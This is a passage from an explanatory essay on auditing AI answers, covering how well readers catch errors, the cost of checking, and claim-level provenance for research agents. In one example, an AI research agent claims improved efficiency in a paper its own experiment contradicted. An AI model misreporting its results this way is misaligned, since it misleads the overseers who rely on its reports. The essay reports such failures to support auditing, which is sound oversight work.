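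The abstract also reports lower trust when people checked citations. Participants chose whether to check, so those who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to do so, as Ding and colleagues' own theory predicts. Their main comparison treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, which makes the statistical evidence look stronger than it is.

If citations do raise trust in unchecked answers, B's readers may accept mistakes they would have questioned without a citation. The break-even model leaves out this effect because it assumes readers accept every unchecked answer from either system.

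Extra attention doesn't guarantee that people notice bad links. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), participants who saw references spent more time on their first task and clicked more, but the researchers found no evidence that invalid links in that task affected participants' trust.

### Whether a check catches the error

A reader's chance of catching an error depends on what the system shows them. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw three passages chosen by a keyword search, and another saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

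The paper reports each group's overall accuracy and how often it accepted answers. These are enough to estimate d. If c is the share of correct answers that people accept, then

accuracy = 0.7c + 0.3d

acceptance = 0.7c + 0.3(1 − d)

Subtracting one from the other removes c. People with the full article had an accuracy of 85.7% and an acceptance rate of 71.5%, so 0.142 = 0.3(2d − 1), which makes d about 0.74. The same calculation for each group gives:

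| What people could see | Time per correct judgement | Wrong answers caught (d) | Correct answers rejected | Share of B's answers to check to match A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 74% | 9% | 68% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 81% | 16% | 62% |
| Model's explanation | 25 seconds | 41% | 2% | Cannot match A |

The explanations made people faster but much worse at catching errors. Overall accuracy still didn't differ significantly between the groups, because most of the answers were correct and people who saw explanations accepted nearly all of those. An audit that reported only overall accuracy would have missed the problem.

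The passages were less useful for answers that combined information from several parts of an article, such as a list of threats to an animal. People judged these answers most accurately when they had the full article, though the difference between the full article and the passages was not statistically significant. People with only the passages tended to reject these answers, perhaps because they couldn't find support for every part.

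The values of d may be too high for ordinary use. Irons and colleagues had a model make up the wrong answers, and some were very wrong, such as placing a Scottish study in Canada. The article always contained the right information, whereas a real citation may lead to an irrelevant or mistaken page. The researchers also excluded responses on articles where people appeared not to have used the supporting information. People may also be less watchful when 10% of answers are wrong than when 30% are.

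The result for explanations may be too pessimistic. The researchers told participants that another AI would check the answer, but had prompted that AI to justify it. A model that looked for evidence on both sides might have helped more.

Explanations do less harm when people can also see the evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study in which people had the evidence documents in front of them. Explanations did not increase over-reliance in that setting, and people often used the documents to identify persuasive but misleading explanations. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises an earlier study with a similar implication. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources they could verify reduced their reliance on wrong ones.

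### Adding the cost of checking

The break-even point treats checks as free and ignores the correct answers that readers reject. Both can be measured in minutes. Suppose acting on a wrong answer costs L minutes, a check takes k minutes, and finding the answer elsewhere after a rejection takes R minutes. If f is the share of correct answers that readers reject, the average cost of checking every answer from B is

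0.10(1 − d)L + k + (0.10d + 0.90f)R

In the full-article group, k is 0.76 minutes, d is 0.74 and f is 0.09. If an independent search takes five minutes and always finds the right answer, the total is about 1.5 + 0.026L minutes per answer. The total is 0.05L for accepting all of A's answers and five minutes for looking up every answer independently.

| Approach | Cost if an error costs 30 minutes | Cost if an error costs 90 minutes | Cost if an error costs 4 hours |
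|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all of A's answers | 1.5 minutes | 4.5 minutes | 12.0 minutes |
| Check all of B's answers against their sources | 2.3 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 7.9 minutes |
| Look up every answer independently | 5.0 minutes | 5.0 minutes | 5.0 minutes |

In this example, accepting A's answers takes the least time overall if an error wastes less than about 65 minutes. Checking B's answers takes the least time if an error wastes between about 65 and 130 minutes, and independent search does beyond that. Someone who looks up every answer independently gets little benefit from either system, except perhaps a good search term.

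If the reader can't tell which of B's answers are riskier, each additional check takes the same expected effort and has the same expected benefit. Either checking all of them or checking none is therefore at least as good as checking half.

The range in which B is best can disappear when its sources take longer to check. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) compared systems that quote their sources with systems that reword and combine them. People found the reworded answers more useful but took up to three times as long to verify the cited information. If each check of B took three times as long, B would never be the best option in this example.

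Bad citations on correct answers have the same effect. In Oumi's February sample, a reader who rejected every overview with an unsupported claim would have rejected 57% of the correct ones. With an f of 0.57, checking B would again never take the least work. The reader could avoid this by checking only the claim that answers the question.

### Auditing a research agent claim by claim

A long report from a research agent may contain dozens of claims, and finding the evidence for each can take longer than judging it. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) propose designing agents for *claim-level auditability*. The agent would record how each claim connects, through intermediate reasoning, to specific passages in the sources, and whether each passage supports or contradicts the claim. A reviewer should be able to check a claim using the report, this record and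 the sources, with far less effort than it took to produce the report.

They define four measures. The last column applies them to an imaginary report with 20 claims:

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path back to a source, divided by all claims | 16 of 20, or 0.80 |
| Provenance soundness | Citations whose source supports the claim, divided by all citations | 18 of 24, or 0.75 |
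| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts between sources that the agent reports, divided by all such conflicts | 1 of 4, or 0.25 |
| Audit effort | Average time an expert needs to check a claim | 3 minutes |

Provenance soundness is essentially citation precision. Contradiction transparency captures something ordinary citation scores miss, but it covers only the sources the agent retrieved. An agent could therefore score 1.0 after a search that found no opposing papers.

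An ordinary activity log records an agent's searches, the pages it opened and the code it ran, but not which result is meant to support which claim. Rasheed and colleagues give an example from The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana that runs experiments and writes papers. It was asked to make a neural network's training more energy-efficient. The experiment used 23% more computation and took 18% longer, but the paper claimed improved efficiency because accuracy had risen. Independent evaluators had to work through the code and logs by hand to find the problem. A link from the word "efficiency" to the measured computation would have exposed it immediately.

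The proposal has two weak points. Rasheed and colleagues define audit effort but don't measure it, and they suggest counting the steps and sources behind a claim instead. That count could be misleading, since one link to a 300-page document may take longer to check than five links to single paragraphs. They also want the record to show why the agent reached its conclusions, but reasoning steps written by a model may be post-rationalised, like any other stated reasoning.

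Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, tested claim-level checking on papers written by AI research agents. They had people label 256 numerical claims from 18 papers and trace each number to the agent's experiment files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were real results that the agents had misattributed. They appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run from the one the paper described.

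Searching the files for a number is a poor test of whether a claim is traceable, because in this study it accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers. The researchers wrote a program that also compares the text around each claim with the description of the result, and checks whether similar numbers nearby would match just as well. Of the 85 claims it certified, people judged 78 (92%) to be traceable. A language model given the same evidence confirmed more of the traceable claims than the program did, but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

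The program left most claims uncertified, though 57% of those in one sample and 72% in another were also traceable. Someone who treated "not certified" as "false" would reject more traceable numbers than untraceable ones, much as B's readers lose information when they reject correct answers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend having a person check uncertified claims. Certification shows only that a number came from the right run, and the experiment may still have been badly designed.

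### What each level of access allows

Tracing a number to an experiment requires the agent's files, which a reader of the finished paper usually doesn't have. Other kinds of audit need other kinds of access:

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | The error rate on questions with known answers, and whether one answer is right, by independent search | Where the answers came from |
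| Citations | Whether each cited page exists and supports its statement | Whether the model received or used the page |
| Retrieved text and logs | What the model received, what it left out, and which step of an agent introduced an error | Whether the model relied on the text or its parametric memory |
| The ability to change the documents and rerun the system | Whether an answer depends on a fact in the documents | Which source the model used when several contain the fact |
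| Weights | Which internal components affect an answer or citation | Which training documents taught the model the fact |
| Training data | Whether a text was in the training data and, with the weights, its estimated influence | Whether the text is true |

The levels from retrieved text down mainly help explain where an answer came from, so a reader who only wants to know whether the answer is right seldom needs them.

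Logs of retrieved text don't help an auditor of system A, which retrieves no documents. For system B, which cites sources, the citations are enough to test whether the sources support the answer, but an auditor needs at least control over the documents to test faithfulness. An auditor needs none of this access to check an answer that comes with a machine-checked proof.

### What the EU requires companies to disclose

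Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training, but the summary does not give the public enough information to trace an answer. The requirement has applied to newly released models since August 2025.

Under the European Commission's template, published in July 2025, providers are asked to name the main public datasets and describe other sources, including private, user and AI-generated data. For material collected from the web, they list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, though smaller companies have a lighter requirement. According to the Act's introductory text, the summary should help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests to exercise their rights. It should therefore be broad rather than technically detailed, and it should protect trade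 secrets.

A summary of this kind might list an encyclopedia and a news site that both mention Kampala, but it wouldn't identify the pages or connect them to a particular answer. Even with a complete list of training documents, an auditor would still have to estimate which ones influenced the model. The summary also doesn't cover pages that a system such as B fetches after training to answer a question, so an auditor can't use it to confirm that B's model received the page it cites.

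An auditor could still use the summary to choose test questions. For instance, if few of the listed domains are from East Africa, the auditor might draw a separate sample of questions about the region, because A's overall error rate of 5% may not apply there.
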